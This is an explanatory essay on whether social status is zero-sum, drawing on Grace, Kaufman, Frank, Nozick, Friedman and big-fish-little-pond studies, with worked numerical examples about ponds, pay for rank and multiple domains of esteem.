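### Do more ponds mean more status?

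The economist David Friedman argued that status is not zero-sum, because people have different values, so two people can each rank above the other in their own eyes. The writer Will Wilkinson made a similar point about pastors, small-town newspaper editors and Scrabble champions, who are often pleased with their standing in the circle they care about. Katja Grace replied to both in *Fragmented status doesn't help*, where she calls these circles "ponds".

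Grace accepts that the total value people get from status may well be positive, since many people rate their own pond more highly than outsiders do. She asks whether gains and losses cancel out, which is how Drissen defines zero-sum. Grace calls this *constant-sum*, and thinks ponds make little difference to whether status is constant-sum. Even if all the members of a pond place it at the top of society, whoever rises within it pushes another member down. The same holds if everybody agrees on one ladder but cares mainly about the people in their own pond.

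Someone who moves to a community where they rank higher pushes down everyone they outrank there. Suppose Mira is 30th in a club of 50 and leaves for another club of 50, where she becomes fifth, a gain of 25 places. The 20 players who were below her in the old club each move up one place, but 46 players in the new club each move down one. The other players have lost a net 26 places, one more than she gained.

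Grace thinks the effect of creating more ponds depends on how people measure status. More ponds make people better off if they count how far they are from the top, but worse off if they count how many people are below them. If they care about what share of their pond ranks below them, more ponds make very high and very low status rarer but leave the total amount of status unchanged.

She suspects that people use a mixture of these measures. The baker of the best rhubarb pie at the state fair may feel important, but less important than the president, and probably less important than someone richer than 90 per cent of the population. This suggests that a high rank in a large hierarchy is worth more than the same rank in a small one.

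Grace concludes that in most straightforward models the number of groups doesn't change the total, but this is true of only one of her three measures. People who mainly want few others above them would gain from smaller groups. Her argument is strongest against people who hope that smaller groups will end competition, since twenty groups of 50 still have twenty contests for first place, each with 49 losers.

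### Groups that rank their own members first

In *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (2018), the software engineer Jeff Kaufman is more optimistic. He imagines that the people of each village rank one another from highest to lowest status and place all outsiders below them. Only people in the same village need to agree on its ranking, so everyone can be near the top of the hierarchy that matters most to them. Birdwatchers can likewise rank all birdwatchers above everyone else.

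If the 1,000 people form 20 such villages, each village ranks all 1,000, with its own 50 members at the top. Even the lowest-ranked villager is 50th on their own village's list, ahead of 950 people. Everyone is therefore in the top 5% on their own village's list, which would be impossible if everyone shared one ranking.

This works only because the villages disagree about who is higher. The average person's place is 25.5 on their own village's list but 525.5 on each of the other nineteen. Across all twenty lists, the average is still 500.5. People do well if they care only about their own village's list, and they don't have to be mistaken about their place on it. But if two villages each want the other to admit to being inferior, at most one can succeed. Anyone who wants strangers' respect is worse off still, since the other nineteen villages each rank that person below all of their own people.

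Grace and Kaufman disagree less than they seem to. Her first model, in which people rank their own pond at the top, is very close to his. Kaufman points out that such rankings let everyone start from a high position, while Grace points out that anyone who climbs further still pushes someone else down.

Kaufman adds a caveat that weakens his model. Even people who socialize only at contra dances, a kind of folk dance, still give a senator or a film star fairly high status. He suggests that a person's status at a dance might be their status in society at large plus their status as a dancer.

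Suppose status in society runs from 0 to 100 and, in the eyes of dancers, being a dancer adds 20. A dancer with 45 then counts as 65 and passes an outsider with 60, but remains far below a senator with 95. All dancers rank above all outsiders only if the bonus is larger than the widest status gap in society. With a smaller bonus, some dancers still rank below many outsiders.

Kaufman belongs to several groups, including Google employees and the effective altruism movement, but he says he can enjoy all his bonuses at once only among people who belong to all the same groups. He thinks that feeling higher in status probably makes people healthier and happier, but warns that the studies are correlational and that high-status people may be healthier because they get better medical care.

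### When people know their wider rank

Small communities would not help much if a high local rank stopped making people feel better once they knew their rank in the wider world. The largest body of evidence on this comes from schools. Herbert Marsh and other researchers have found that students think less of their own academic ability when their schoolmates or classmates are stronger. They call this the *big-fish-little-pond effect*.

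*The Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) combined 33 studies of about 1.28 million students. Among students with the same achievement, those in a class or school one standard deviation stronger rated their own ability 0.28 standard deviations lower on average. The effect was larger in high schools (0.32) than in primary schools (0.21). Marsh's studies in this collection include one of 305 primary pupils, with an effect of 0.27, and one of 276,165 students, with an effect of 0.30. But effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.76 across studies, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular school.

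Comparison with classmates seems to cause the big-fish-little-pond effect. In *Clarifying the relationships between the Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect (BFLPE) and social comparison*, Huguet, Dumas and colleagues (2009) found that the effect disappeared once they controlled for how students thought they compared with their class.

However, students do not seem to compare themselves mainly with a still smaller circle, such as their friends. Jansen, Boda and Lorenz (2022), in *Social Comparison Effects on Academic Self-Concepts*, followed 2,438 German students in 117 classes from grade 9 to grade 10. A strong class lowered students' opinion of their ability, but the achievement of their friends, their study partners or the peers they considered popular made little further difference. Choosing lower-achieving friends may therefore do little to offset the effect of a strong class. Students may find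 it hard to ignore classmates they sit with every day, and some teachers also grade students relative to their class.

These students often had only a rough idea of how they ranked nationally, but laboratory experiments can control exactly what people know. *The Local Dominance Effect in Self-Evaluation* (Zell and Alicke, 2010) reviews a series of such experiments. In one, students took a verbal reasoning test in groups of five. The experimenters then gave them invented results, telling them whether they were best or worst in their group and how they compared with more than 1,000 earlier participants from the same university. Students told they were best of the five but only at the 32nd percentile overall rated their ability higher, and felt better, than students told they were worst of the five but at the 84th percentile.

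When the students received only the wider result, it affected them strongly, so they had not simply failed to understand percentiles. In another experiment, about 80 per cent said they would rather know how they compared with 1,500 people than with their group of five, and they rated the wider comparison as much more useful. In a third, a full printout of several hundred scores did not weaken the influence of local rank.

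*Mere Categorization and the Frog‐Pond Effect* (Alicke, Zell and Bloom, 2010) shows that even a small group formed at random can affect how people judge themselves. In its experiment, 100 students came to a laboratory ten at a time, and each ten drew letters from a hat to form two groups of five. Every student heard that they had correctly judged 9 out of 15 statements as true or false. Some also heard that they ranked sixth of the ten but first in their five, and others that they ranked fifth of the ten but last in their five.

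On a scale from 1 to 7, the students in sixth place rated themselves at 5.70 and those in fifth place at 4.78, a difference of 0.90 standard deviations. When students had no information about the groups of five, those in sixth place rated themselves at 5.00 and those in fifth at 5.33, which was not a statistically significant difference. The sample was small, and the significance tests were one-sided. Alicke and colleagues expect the effect to fail at some point. They don't know whether someone who was eighth overall but first locally would still feel better than someone who was third overall but last locally.

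Later experiments have mostly also found that local rank outweighs wider rank. Rozgonjuk, in a student paper at the University of Tartu in Estonia, got this result when partly repeating one of the earlier studies. *Even when you're a member of an elite group* (Warren, 2020) describes a stricter test by Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick. Some participants heard that they had done far better than most students at a weak university, but better than only 35 per cent of Americans. Others heard that they had done far worse than most students at a strong university, but better than 65 per cent of Americans. The first group still rated their ability higher than the second did, but the gap was smaller than when participants heard no national result.

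However, some findings suggest that a high rank in a wider group can soften a local defeat. Zell and Alicke describe an experiment in which people had done worse than one other person present. Those who also heard that they had done very well compared with a larger sample rated their performance higher than those who did not.

This can happen in large groups too. Lesick and Zell (2023), in *Race-Ethnicity and the Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect in the United States*, gave 213 Black and White American adults made-up results on a test of social perception. Some participants were told that they had done much better than others of their own race, but that their race had done much worse than the other. The rest were told the reverse. Those who were told they ranked high in the lower-scoring race rated themselves much more highly than the rest, by 1.19 standard deviations among White participants and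 1.40 among Black participants. The differences in mood were smaller, at 0.58 and 0.98.

These "ponds" contain tens or hundreds of millions of people. Rank within one's own group seems to matter, whatever the group's size. That supports the general idea of plural hierarchies but weakens the case for small communities in particular, since most people in groups this large still rank millions of places from the top.

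Lesick and Zell expected the effect to be weaker among people who identify strongly with their group, as earlier studies had found, but their results did not show this. Such people may take pride or shame in how the whole group does. If the earlier studies are right, the most committed members of a subculture would also care how outsiders rank it.

All these experiments measure how people rate their ability or how they feel a few minutes after an unimportant test. Someone who wants to be good at mathematics and feels brilliant in a weak class may be wrong about her ability, but if she only wants to be the best in the class, she has succeeded.

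### Respect in face-to-face groups

*The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) compared sociometric status with income and education as predictors of well-being. Sociometric status is the respect and admiration a person has in face-to-face groups, such as friends or colleagues. The measure of well-being combined life satisfaction with the balance of good and bad feelings.

In the first of four studies, 80 members of 12 student groups rated one another. Students whose standing was one standard deviation higher reported well-being about 0.35 standard deviations higher. Family income relative to the group made no detectable difference. In another study, Anderson and colleagues followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it, when most had moved from a class to a workplace. Their happiness tended to rise or fall with their standing.

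They also ran an experiment with 228 people. Some compared themselves with people who had no respect or influence in any of their groups, and others with people who had a great deal. The first comparison left participants happier than the second. Similar comparisons with people of very low or very high wealth, education and job status made no difference.

In a survey of 315 Americans, people who were more respected in their three most important groups were happier, even after allowing for income, education and how outgoing they were. When Anderson and colleagues also allowed for how accepted people felt, respect no longer had a statistically significant association with well-being. They conclude that respect makes people happy partly by making them feel accepted.

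If so, small communities could do more good than the counting suggests, because a group can accept all its members but cannot rank them all highly. The survey questions are also consistent with this, since everyone in a group of friends could truthfully agree that "others admire me". The answers therefore measure esteem at least as much as rank.

People can also belong to several small groups and take their sense of worth from the one where they rank highest. The medical student who wrote *How to Game Status Hierarchies* (2012) had left a successful career in another field, and kept most friendships outside medicine partly to avoid always being at the bottom of its hierarchy. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Gwern quotes, thinks this makes people less violent. If another driver insults him, he can remind himself that he is a professor at Harvard, whereas a man whose only source of worth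 is his standing on the street might pull out a gun.

This works less well for people who rank low in every group they join. In the American survey, people who felt respected in one of their three groups tended to feel respected in the others. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.35 between any two groups. With a correlation that weak, many people stand much higher in one group than in another, but someone who gets little respect from colleagues is still more likely than average to get little from friends. Since people rated their own standing, part of the correlation may reflect general self-confidence rather than what others thought of them.

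## Who would accept the low places

A group that ranks its members can keep them only if some have a reason to stay at the bottom. Someone has to be last, and that person may leave, since most people can leave a club, a job or a circle of friends. If nobody in a chess club of twenty is willing to be last, the twentieth player leaves, which puts the nineteenth in last place, and so on until only one player remains.

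### Paying people to rank low

In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), Robert Frank argued that people often accept low rank for money. He started from a puzzle about wages. Economists usually expect employers to compete until each worker earns roughly their *marginal product*, the value they add to the firm. If someone adds $500,000 a year but earns $350,000, a rival firm could offer $400,000 and still make $100,000, and other firms could then bid higher. Yet within most organisations pay varies much less than productivity, according to *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, the writer Rob Henderson's account of the book. The best workers seem to earn less than they produce and the worst more.

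Frank argues that people care how they rank among their colleagues. Workers who dislike being near the bottom could join a firm where everyone is about as productive as they are, so a firm that also employs more productive workers has to pay them extra to stay. It can afford this because its best workers enjoy their high rank and will accept lower pay to keep it. David Friedman, in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, says the less productive worker contributes something immaterial but real to the firm, because colleagues are happier when someone ranks below them.

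Suppose Ruth produces 50,000 euros' worth of work a year, Sam 40,000 and Lena 30,000. Each could earn that amount in a firm where everyone is equally productive. Ruth would give up as much as 6,000 euros a year to be the best in a firm with Sam and Lena. Sam doesn't mind being in the middle, and Lena would need at least 4,000 euros extra a year to accept being last.

| | Produces | Earns in the mixed firm | Value of rank to the worker | Gain over a firm of equals |
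|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50,000 | 45,000 | +6,000 | +1,000 |
| Sam | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena | 30,000 | 35,000 | −4,000 | +1,000 |

The firm pays out exactly what the three produce in total, but Ruth earns only 10,000 euros more than Lena despite producing 20,000 more. Ruth has in effect bought her rank from Lena. *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* (Frank 1984) shows with a different example that such exchanges can benefit some workers and harm none, compared with paying everyone their marginal product.

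The bargain depends on Lena minding low rank less than Ruth enjoys high rank. If Lena needed 7,000 euros to accept being last, Ruth would not pay enough to keep her, and Lena would leave. If Ruth valued the top place at 5,000 euros and Lena needed 5,000 to accept the bottom one, neither could gain from working together. People can therefore buy high local rank only where some want it more than others do.

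They may also differ in how much they can afford. In *Social status and economic performance*, a survey of economic research, Weiss and Fershtman (1998) expect people to pay more for status as they become wealthier. Lena may accept the low place because she needs the money, even if she cares about rank as much as Ruth does. The payment makes her willing to stay, but it doesn't satisfy any desire she has to be the best in the firm.

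### Do firms really pay for low rank?

Frank drew his evidence largely from pay scales that looked too flat. Among economists at the University of Michigan in 1983–84, the highest salary was only a little more than double the lowest. He also wrote that the best carpenter in a house-building crew may produce twice as much as the worst but rarely earns even 30 per cent more.

He also pointed to job titles, which can reward people without raising their pay. One New York advertising agency with 1,100 employees had 150 vice presidents, 11 senior vice presidents and 11 executive vice presidents. It presumably needed the higher titles because so many people were already vice presidents. Rob Henderson cites a survey of 1,500 office workers in which seven out of ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive title, which suggests that people will give up money for status.

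The economist David Henderson criticises the Michigan example in an essay quoted in *David Henderson on Robert Frank* (2007). He argues that Michigan's salaries are a poor test of how a free market sets wages because it is a government university. He adds that the salary figures leave out the lighter teaching and extra research money that universities give their stars. The research money could also fit Frank's view. He thinks universities prefer it to higher salaries because colleagues would resent a professor who could afford expensive holidays and private schools.

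David Henderson also notes that by 2007 Frank was describing firms where top managers earned a huge multiple of the pay at the bottom. Frank said that the norms against poaching other firms' managers had begun to break down. If those norms had been holding top pay down, the earlier flat pay scales were weaker evidence that managers were accepting lower pay in exchange for high rank.

Cardoso (2007), in *Big fish in small pond or small fish in big pond?*, tested Frank's theory on 1.8 million workers in Portuguese private firms between 1991 and 2000. By following the same people over time, she could allow for lasting differences in ability. If workers give up pay for rank, equally productive people should earn less when they rank higher in their firm. She found instead that a rise of ten percentage points in rank went with wages 5 to 6 per cent higher.

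This result is weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests, because Cardoso measured rank by wages. A worker who gets a raise moves up the firm's wage ranking, so higher pay and higher rank go together almost by definition. A fair test would measure productivity or standing separately from wages.

Cardoso also measured status by the public prestige of people's occupations. Prestigious occupations paid better overall, but their advantage was smaller in firms with a wide mix of more and less prestigious jobs. She takes this as a sign that people accept lower pay in exchange for prestige when their colleagues have less of it. If so, they are giving up pay for standing that the whole society recognises. Frank had suggested that some workers care more about impressing old classmates than about their rank at work, and such people would prefer higher pay to higher rank at work.

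Buntrock (2014), in *Rank and Job Search*, used American employment records and found that people who earned less than most of their colleagues were more likely to quit. Among these low-ranked workers, earnings then rose more for those who quit than for those who stayed. They may have quit because they disliked their rank, or simply because they realised that other firms would pay them more.

Frank later extended his argument from firms to whole countries, suggesting that taxing the rich to help the poor resembles the bargain people strike at work. Friedman objects that the theory concerns people who are close to one another, such as colleagues, whereas most people who benefit from redistribution are strangers to those who pay for it. He adds that if everyone gained by ranking above others, everyone would have a reason to want others to be poorer. In the three-person firm, Ruth would not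 have to pay for her high rank if Lena could not leave.

### Communities that everyone can leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked what communities would be like if everyone were completely free to leave. In his thought experiment, you can create any world you like, with any inhabitants, by imagining it. Every inhabitant has the same power and can leave for a world of their own. Nozick calls a world that people can leave in this way an *association*. An association is *stable* if none of its members can imagine another stable association they would rather join.

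An association in which you were an absolute monarch exploiting everyone else would be unstable. Your subjects would be better off without you, so they would leave together and set up the same community without you. The same applies to any ruling group that the others would be better off without. In general, an association is unstable if some of its members could form a smaller one in which each of them would be better off. Economists call the set of outcomes that pass a similar test the *core* of a game.

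Nozick then argues that a community will admit a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from that person's presence as they give up. Other communities also want the newcomer, so they raise their offers until they reach this limit. Each person therefore receives what their presence is worth to the others. The exceptions are gifts and communities whose members all accept a different rule, such as equal shares.

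Someone who wants admirers faces the same limit. Suppose Victor, a singer, wants nineteen people to live around him and treat him as their superior. Each would want 300 euros a year in compensation for the low rank, but values his concerts at 500 euros a year, so they stay. If the concerts were worth only 200 euros to each, they would leave. Even if they valued the concerts at 500, he could lose them to an equally good singer who demanded less deference.

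Nozick does not let Victor avoid the problem by imagining nineteen people whose greatest wish is to admire him. If people could create inhabitants who most wanted to live in their world, even abject slaves might choose to stay, and the freedom to leave would protect nobody. His rule covers all beings with the same full rights as humans, so it would apply to artificial players created to fill the bottom of a ranking only if they had those rights.

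Nozick also makes a stronger claim: "No one will choose to be a queen bee." He reasons that people care about how much they get from a community, which can be more than the others give up. Someone may benefit greatly from living among talented people, who give up nothing as a result. So he thinks everyone would rather live with people whose talents are different from their own but equal to them than be the one outstanding person among mediocre ones. In his view, a stable association would not consist of narcissists competing to be first at the same things.

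This conclusion depends on an assumption about what people enjoy. Someone like Ruth, who will pay to be the best, might prefer less talented company. According to Plutarch, Julius Caesar said that he would rather be first in a village than second in Rome. Such people can still have inferiors who are free to leave, but they have to make staying worthwhile for them.

Nozick doesn't prove that stable associations exist. If a community of *n* people produces *n*² units of benefit and divides them equally, each member gets *n* units. People will always want to move to a larger community, so no finite one is stable.

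Freedom to leave can also strengthen people at the top. Weiss and Fershtman describe a model by the economist John Harsanyi in which people defer to others they value and might otherwise lose. The highest status goes to those who are useful to the group and have good opportunities elsewhere. If Victor is free to go, his neighbours may flatter him to keep the concerts. Someone who does not care for music may also flatter him to please a friend who does.

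In the real world, people cannot invent companions, and moving is expensive. Nozick also notes that some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. As Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*, a community can therefore be stable even if its members would prefer to live elsewhere. A villager who has spent forty years at the bottom of the local hierarchy may have stayed only because she could not afford to leave.

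### First in the village or second in Rome

Caesar's choice depends on two things that people want from a group, a high place in it and good company. Damiano, Li and Suen (2008), in *First in Village or Second in Rome?*, worked out mathematically where people end up when they want both. Their model has two organisations, A and B, of equal size, and together these have exactly enough room for everyone. People differ only in ability. The value to a person of belonging to an organisation is

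*V* = *αr* + *m*

where *r* is the share of its members who rank below that person, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and *m* is the members' average ability. The number *α*, which is the same for everybody, measures how much people care about rank compared with good company.

A full organisation will still admit anyone more able than its least able member. An arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody who could move would want to. It is stable if a small disturbance does not set off a chain of further moves.

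Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The upper half of the population then has an average ability of 75 and the lower half an average of 25, a difference of 50. The only stable grouping depends on *α*:

- If *α* is 50 or less, the abler half all join one organisation and the rest join the other.
- If *α* is between 50 and 100, the most able are all in A and the least able are all in B, while those between them divide equally between the two.
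- If *α* is 100 or more, both organisations have the same mix of abilities.

For other distributions of ability, the lower threshold is the average ability of the upper half minus that of the lower half, and the upper threshold is the highest ability minus the lowest.

If *α* = 80, rising from the bottom of an organisation to the top is worth as much as 80 points of average ability. In the stable grouping, A has an average of 66 and B an average of 34. Everyone above 80 is in A, everyone below 20 is in B, and people between 20 and 80 are split equally between the two. These people are equally happy in either place because B's average is 32 points lower, but they rank 40 percentage points higher there, which is worth 32 points (0.4 × 80).

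| Ability | Share below them in A | Value of A | Share below them in B | Value of B | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 146 | 100% | 114 | A |
| 80 | 60% | 114 | 100% | 114 | Either |
| 50 | 30% | 90 | 70% | 90 | Either |
| 20 | 0% | 66 | 40% | 66 | Either |
| 10 | 0% | 66 | 20% | 50 | B, because A will not admit them |
| 0 | 0% | 66 | 0% | 34 | B, because A will not admit them |

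People are at the bottom of the two organisations for different reasons. Someone with an ability of 20 who is last in A could have outranked 40 per cent of B, but accepts last place to have better colleagues. Someone with an ability of 10 would also rather be last in A, but A will not take them. The least able person is last in B and would be last anywhere. In the model, belonging to neither organisation is worth nothing, so even this person stays.

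An equal mix in both organisations would also be an equilibrium here, but an unstable one. If A's average rose one point above B's, abler people would prefer A, and their moves would widen the gap to about 1.2 points. The gap would keep growing until it reached 32 points. Two organisations that start out the same can therefore become a strong one and a weak one, even though everyone cares a good deal about rank.

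Sorting does not create more high rank. However people divide in this example, the formula above gives an average value of 90 per person. Of this, 40 is half the total weight on rank, and 50 is the average ability of the population. This fits the earlier finding that dividing a group leaves the average percentile rank almost unchanged.

Damiano and colleagues get a different result if abler people benefit more from both rank and good company. Too many able people then choose the weaker organisation, because they enjoy its high places and don't consider that their departure lowers the average in the stronger one. With *α* = 80, complete separation by ability would produce the most total benefit. But this conclusion depends on counting benefits to able people as larger from the start, and separation would do nothing for those at the bottom of B.

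The model also implies that when schools or employers treat their members more equally, they can become more divided from one another by ability. If a school gives fewer prizes and privileges to its best pupils, ranking highly there matters less, so families of able pupils compete harder to get into the school with the best pupils.

Texas changed its policy in the opposite direction when it guaranteed a place at a public university to pupils who finished in the top tenth of their high school. A study that Damiano and colleagues cite found that families who changed their choice of high school because of the law tended to pick one where their child was likely to be in the top tenth. These families may have wanted the university place more than the rank, but they did choose schools where their child was likely to rank high once high rank brought a larger reward.

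Being among high achievers also has benefits. *What is essential is visible to the eye* (2023), a study of Italian students, found that a student's visible rank affected how they saw themselves and how well they later did. But having higher-achieving classmates helped students even after allowing for the rank they lost by being among them. Students who had ranked highly also tended to choose high schools with stronger pupils, as one would expect if they cared about more than being the best.

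### When nobody pays the people at the bottom

In Frank's firm the least productive worker gets extra pay, but *Competing for Talents* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) suggests that such people may get nothing. In its model, two organisations decide how to divide their resources among their ranks. Both spend most of them on the higher ranks, because talented people attract others, and members of low ability receive nothing from either.

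The models differ in what a low-ranked member does for everyone else. Lena makes Ruth happier by ranking below her, and can earn her full marginal product elsewhere if Ruth will not pay. In *Competing for Talents*, a less able member lowers the quality of the group and has no better place to go. People at the bottom can therefore expect compensation only if they have a reasonable alternative and others value their presence or their work. A weak player may be welcome in a chess club that needs opponents but not in an orchestra.

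People with middling abilities have more bargaining power because both organisations can use them. Damiano and colleagues conclude from their earlier model that the stronger organisation should favour its lower-ranked members, who might otherwise leave for high places in the weaker one. The weaker organisation should favour its higher-ranked members, who might also leave. The lowest-ranked members of a strong group may therefore get some compensation, but those of a weak group get none.

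### Being low without minding

Low rank in a good group can also bring status outside it. Weiss and Fershtman note that all members of a group share in its reputation, whatever their individual qualities. Rob Henderson has met several academics who turned down better-paid, tenure-track jobs at middling universities to stay on as lecturers at top ones. They rank low among their colleagues, but outsiders may be more impressed by the university's name than by the job title. If the lecturers care mainly about what outsiders think, they have the higher rank they want.

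According to Weiss and Fershtman, immigrants and guest workers are more willing to take low-status jobs partly because they don't compare themselves with local workers. Their example is the large migration from the former Soviet Union to Israel. The immigrants found work quickly, but after five years only 30 per cent had jobs at the level they had held before, and they reported almost no social contact with native Israelis. This separation may have made low rank easier to bear, but isolation is also harmful, and many of them probably had little choice of job.

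Someone may therefore accept a low place without having their desire for rank satisfied. Lena would still like to rank higher, but has accepted money instead. The weakest member of a strong orchestra may also wish to be its best player, but care more about playing with good musicians. Both trades are reasonable, yet they leave each person with a desire that conflicts with someone else's.

Someone who comes to the chess club for the company and does not care how well she plays loses nothing by ranking twentieth. She may still care a great deal about her rank in something else.

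## Many domains of esteem with no agreed weighting

A woman who ranks last at her chess club may have the best garden in town. If she cares more about gardening than chess, she can still think well of herself, and no one has to leave the club, form a smaller one or pay her to stay at the bottom. Nozick and Friedman both thought that many people could do this, as long as they valued different things and did not all agree on which mattered most.

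### Why comparison moves from one quality to another

Nozick asks why an envious person who cannot have something would rather others didn't have it either, even though he gains nothing from their loss. He suggests that other people's success threatens the envious person's self-esteem, because people judge how well they do something by how well others do it. Suppose a man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 out of 150 jump shots, while everyone else there can sink only one. The whole village thinks he is very good. Then Jerry West, a star of American professional basketball, arrives. The man shoots as well as before, but he no longer thinks he is good at it.

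Progress for everyone would not solve this problem. Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. Nozick replies that someone only as good as Aristotle would then have trouble with self-esteem. People take no pride in having thumbs, because everyone has them. Students are proud of a place at a prestigious college in their last months of high school, but much less so once everyone they meet has one too. Nozick concludes that self-esteem depends on *differentiating characteristics*, the qualities that set a person apart.

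If a society made everyone equally wealthy, people might start to compare their intelligence, looks or athletic skill instead. Different people would feel inferior, but there might be just as many of them. Nozick suggests that some simple assumptions could lead to a "principle of the conservation of envy", though he doesn't say what they are. But he also worries that envy would grow more severe if people differed in fewer ways, because more of them would do badly in every way that was left. That fits badly with such a principle, because it implies that envy should be milder when people differ in many ways.

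Nozick allows that some of the most important qualities may not be comparative. It makes sense to want to be as enlightened as possible, but he finds it bizarre to want to be the most enlightened person alive. Someone who wants enlightenment for its own sake isn't seeking a rank, so other people's progress can't thwart that desire.

### Different weightings of the same qualities

In Nozick's simple model, each person has a score on each of several qualities and a personal weighting of those qualities. People turn these scores into an overall opinion of themselves in different ways. Some add up their weighted scores. Others are content if they do well on one reasonably important quality, which is close to having a some-scale desire. They can only gain from having more qualities to choose from. But some think badly of themselves if they fail at anything important, so each new quality gives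 them another chance to fail.

Suppose Mira counts attack double when judging chess players, and Tom counts the endgame double. They and a third player, Ada, have the following scores out of ten.

| | Attack | Endgame | Total if both count equally | Total by Mira's weighting | Total by Tom's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 9 | 5 | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Tom | 5 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| Ada | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

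Mira and Tom each come first by their own weighting. Ada is second at both skills, but however she weighs them, either Mira or Tom ranks ahead of her. To come first, she would have to excel at something else that she thinks important in a chess player, such as knowledge of openings.

Nozick also considers someone who scores lower than everyone else on every quality other people value. Friends might tell her she has made more of her limited abilities than most people have made of theirs. He points out that this consoles her only by adding a comparison in which she does well.

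He concludes that the best way for a society to avoid wide differences in self-esteem is to have "no common weighting of dimensions". People would value different qualities, and to different degrees. Each person would then be more likely to do reasonably well at something that some others also thought important.

### Everyone at the top of a ladder

Friedman, in *The Economics of Status*, traces the same idea to his undergraduate years at Harvard. Students passionate about drama were sure that they were the most important people at the university and that everyone else was there to be their audience. Student politicians were just as sure of their own importance, and thought their friends were there to vote for them. Friedman called this the perfect social system, with "everyone at the top of his own ladder". He admits that he is exaggerating and that some students no doubt saw themselves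 at the bottom.

Friedman's claim that two people can each outrank the other is about how each person sees their own status, not how others see it. The student actor has a high opinion of himself, but the politician thinks of him as one more vote.

Some of Friedman's other examples do involve the opinions of others. A male nurse may have a job with fairly low status but also be King of the Middle Kingdom in the Society for Creative Anachronism, a club whose members re-enact the Middle Ages. His rank in the club doesn't lower the status of the doctors at his hospital, but it does disappoint any other member who wanted to be king. A schoolteacher likewise has great authority for most of the working day, but only because the pupils have less. These examples show that someone can rise in one circle without lowering anyone in another, but not that people can rise within a circle without lowering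 others in it.

The same is true of Friedman's example of advertising. An advertisement can make a perfume prestigious among people who believe it. People who never see the advertisement lose no status by not buying the perfume, but people who believe it and can't afford the perfume do lose status.

### How many people would rank highly somewhere

Suppose a society ranks everyone in *k* domains of esteem, such as music, cookery and chess, and a person's rank in each domain is independent of their rank in the others. Each person then has a 90 per cent chance of missing the top tenth in any one domain, and a 0.9ᵏ chance of missing it in all of them. The share of people in the top tenth of at least one domain is therefore 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is about 52 per cent with 7 domains and about 90 per cent with 22.

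In reality, people who do well in one domain often do well in others. To see how much this matters, suppose that any two domains have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical rankings. In a simple model of this kind, each person has one general ability *G*, which helps in every domain, and a separate special ability *E* for each domain. All of these follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of one another. Then

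ability in a domain = √0.5 × *G* + √0.5 × *E*

The top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so a person misses it whenever *E* is below 1.81 − *G*. Someone with general ability *G* misses the top tenth in all *k* domains with probability Φ(1.81 − *G*)ᵏ, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. The average of this probability over the population is the share of people in no top tenth. The table shows the share in at least one.

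| Number of domains | Independent domains | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 7 | 52% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 22 | 90% | 53% |
| 50 | 99% | 65% |

With a correlation of 0.5, it would take nearly 800 domains to put 90 per cent of people in the top tenth of at least one domain. Both columns have the same number of high places, but fewer people hold them when the domains correlate. Twenty-two domains give an average of 2.2 top-tenth places per person. People with at least one such place hold an average of 2.4 if the domains are independent and 4.1 if they correlate.

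The people who miss out are mostly those with low general ability, and adding domains helps them least, although they most need another place to excel. With 22 correlated domains, someone whose general ability is one standard deviation above average is almost certain to be in the top tenth of at least one. The chance is 54 per cent for someone of average general ability and 5 per cent for someone one standard deviation below average.

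At least ten domains are needed to put everyone in a top tenth, and ten are enough only if nobody is in the top tenth of more than one. If rankings in the ten domains are independent, about a third of people are in no top tenth. The desire to be first is much harder to satisfy, since 22 domains in a town of 1,000 people have only 22 first places.

By symmetry, the table also gives the share of people who are in the *bottom* tenth of at least one domain. With 22 independent domains, 90 per cent of people are in a bottom tenth somewhere, and 81 per cent are in both a top tenth and a bottom tenth. Someone who needs only one success will probably be content with many domains, but someone who cannot bear to fail at anything would be better off with a single domain.

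The calculation also includes success in domains that people may not value. Someone who values only 7 of the 22 independent domains has a 52 per cent chance of being in the top tenth of at least one domain she values. Her chance is higher if she came to value those seven because she is good at them.

### Caring more about the contests one wins

In an online discussion of whether status is zero-sum, one participant suggested that some kinds are not, such as being the best left-handed minor-league pitcher by runs allowed. Another objected that many small zero-sum games still add up to zero, which is similar to Grace's point about ponds.

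The answer to this objection is that gains and losses in rank may add up to zero even when their value to people does not, as Drissen argued about competition in general. Suppose Mira and Tom play each other at slow chess and at blitz. Mira cares more about slow chess, so she gains or loses 5 there but only 1 at blitz. Tom cares more about blitz, so he gains or loses 5 at blitz and 1 at slow chess. If Mira wins at slow chess and Tom wins at blitz, each gains 5 and loses 1, so both are better off by 4, although each contest had one winner and one loser.

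If both cared mainly about slow chess, Mira would gain 4 overall and Tom would lose 4, and the second contest would not help. If each won the game that mattered less to them, both would lose 4. So besides having a variety of contests to enter, people have to care about different ones and do well at those they care about.

This holds for any number of people and scales. Let *r* be a person's position on a scale, measured from the average so that positions on each scale add up to zero. Let *w* be how much that person cares about the scale. The total value is the sum of *w* × *r* over all people and scales. If everyone cares equally about a scale, it adds nothing to the total, however many other scales there are. The total rises above zero when people who rank high on a scale tend to care more about it than those who rank low.

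In the extreme case, only one person cares who is the best left-handed minor-league pitcher. If he is the best, he gains and nobody loses, but nobody else admires him for it.

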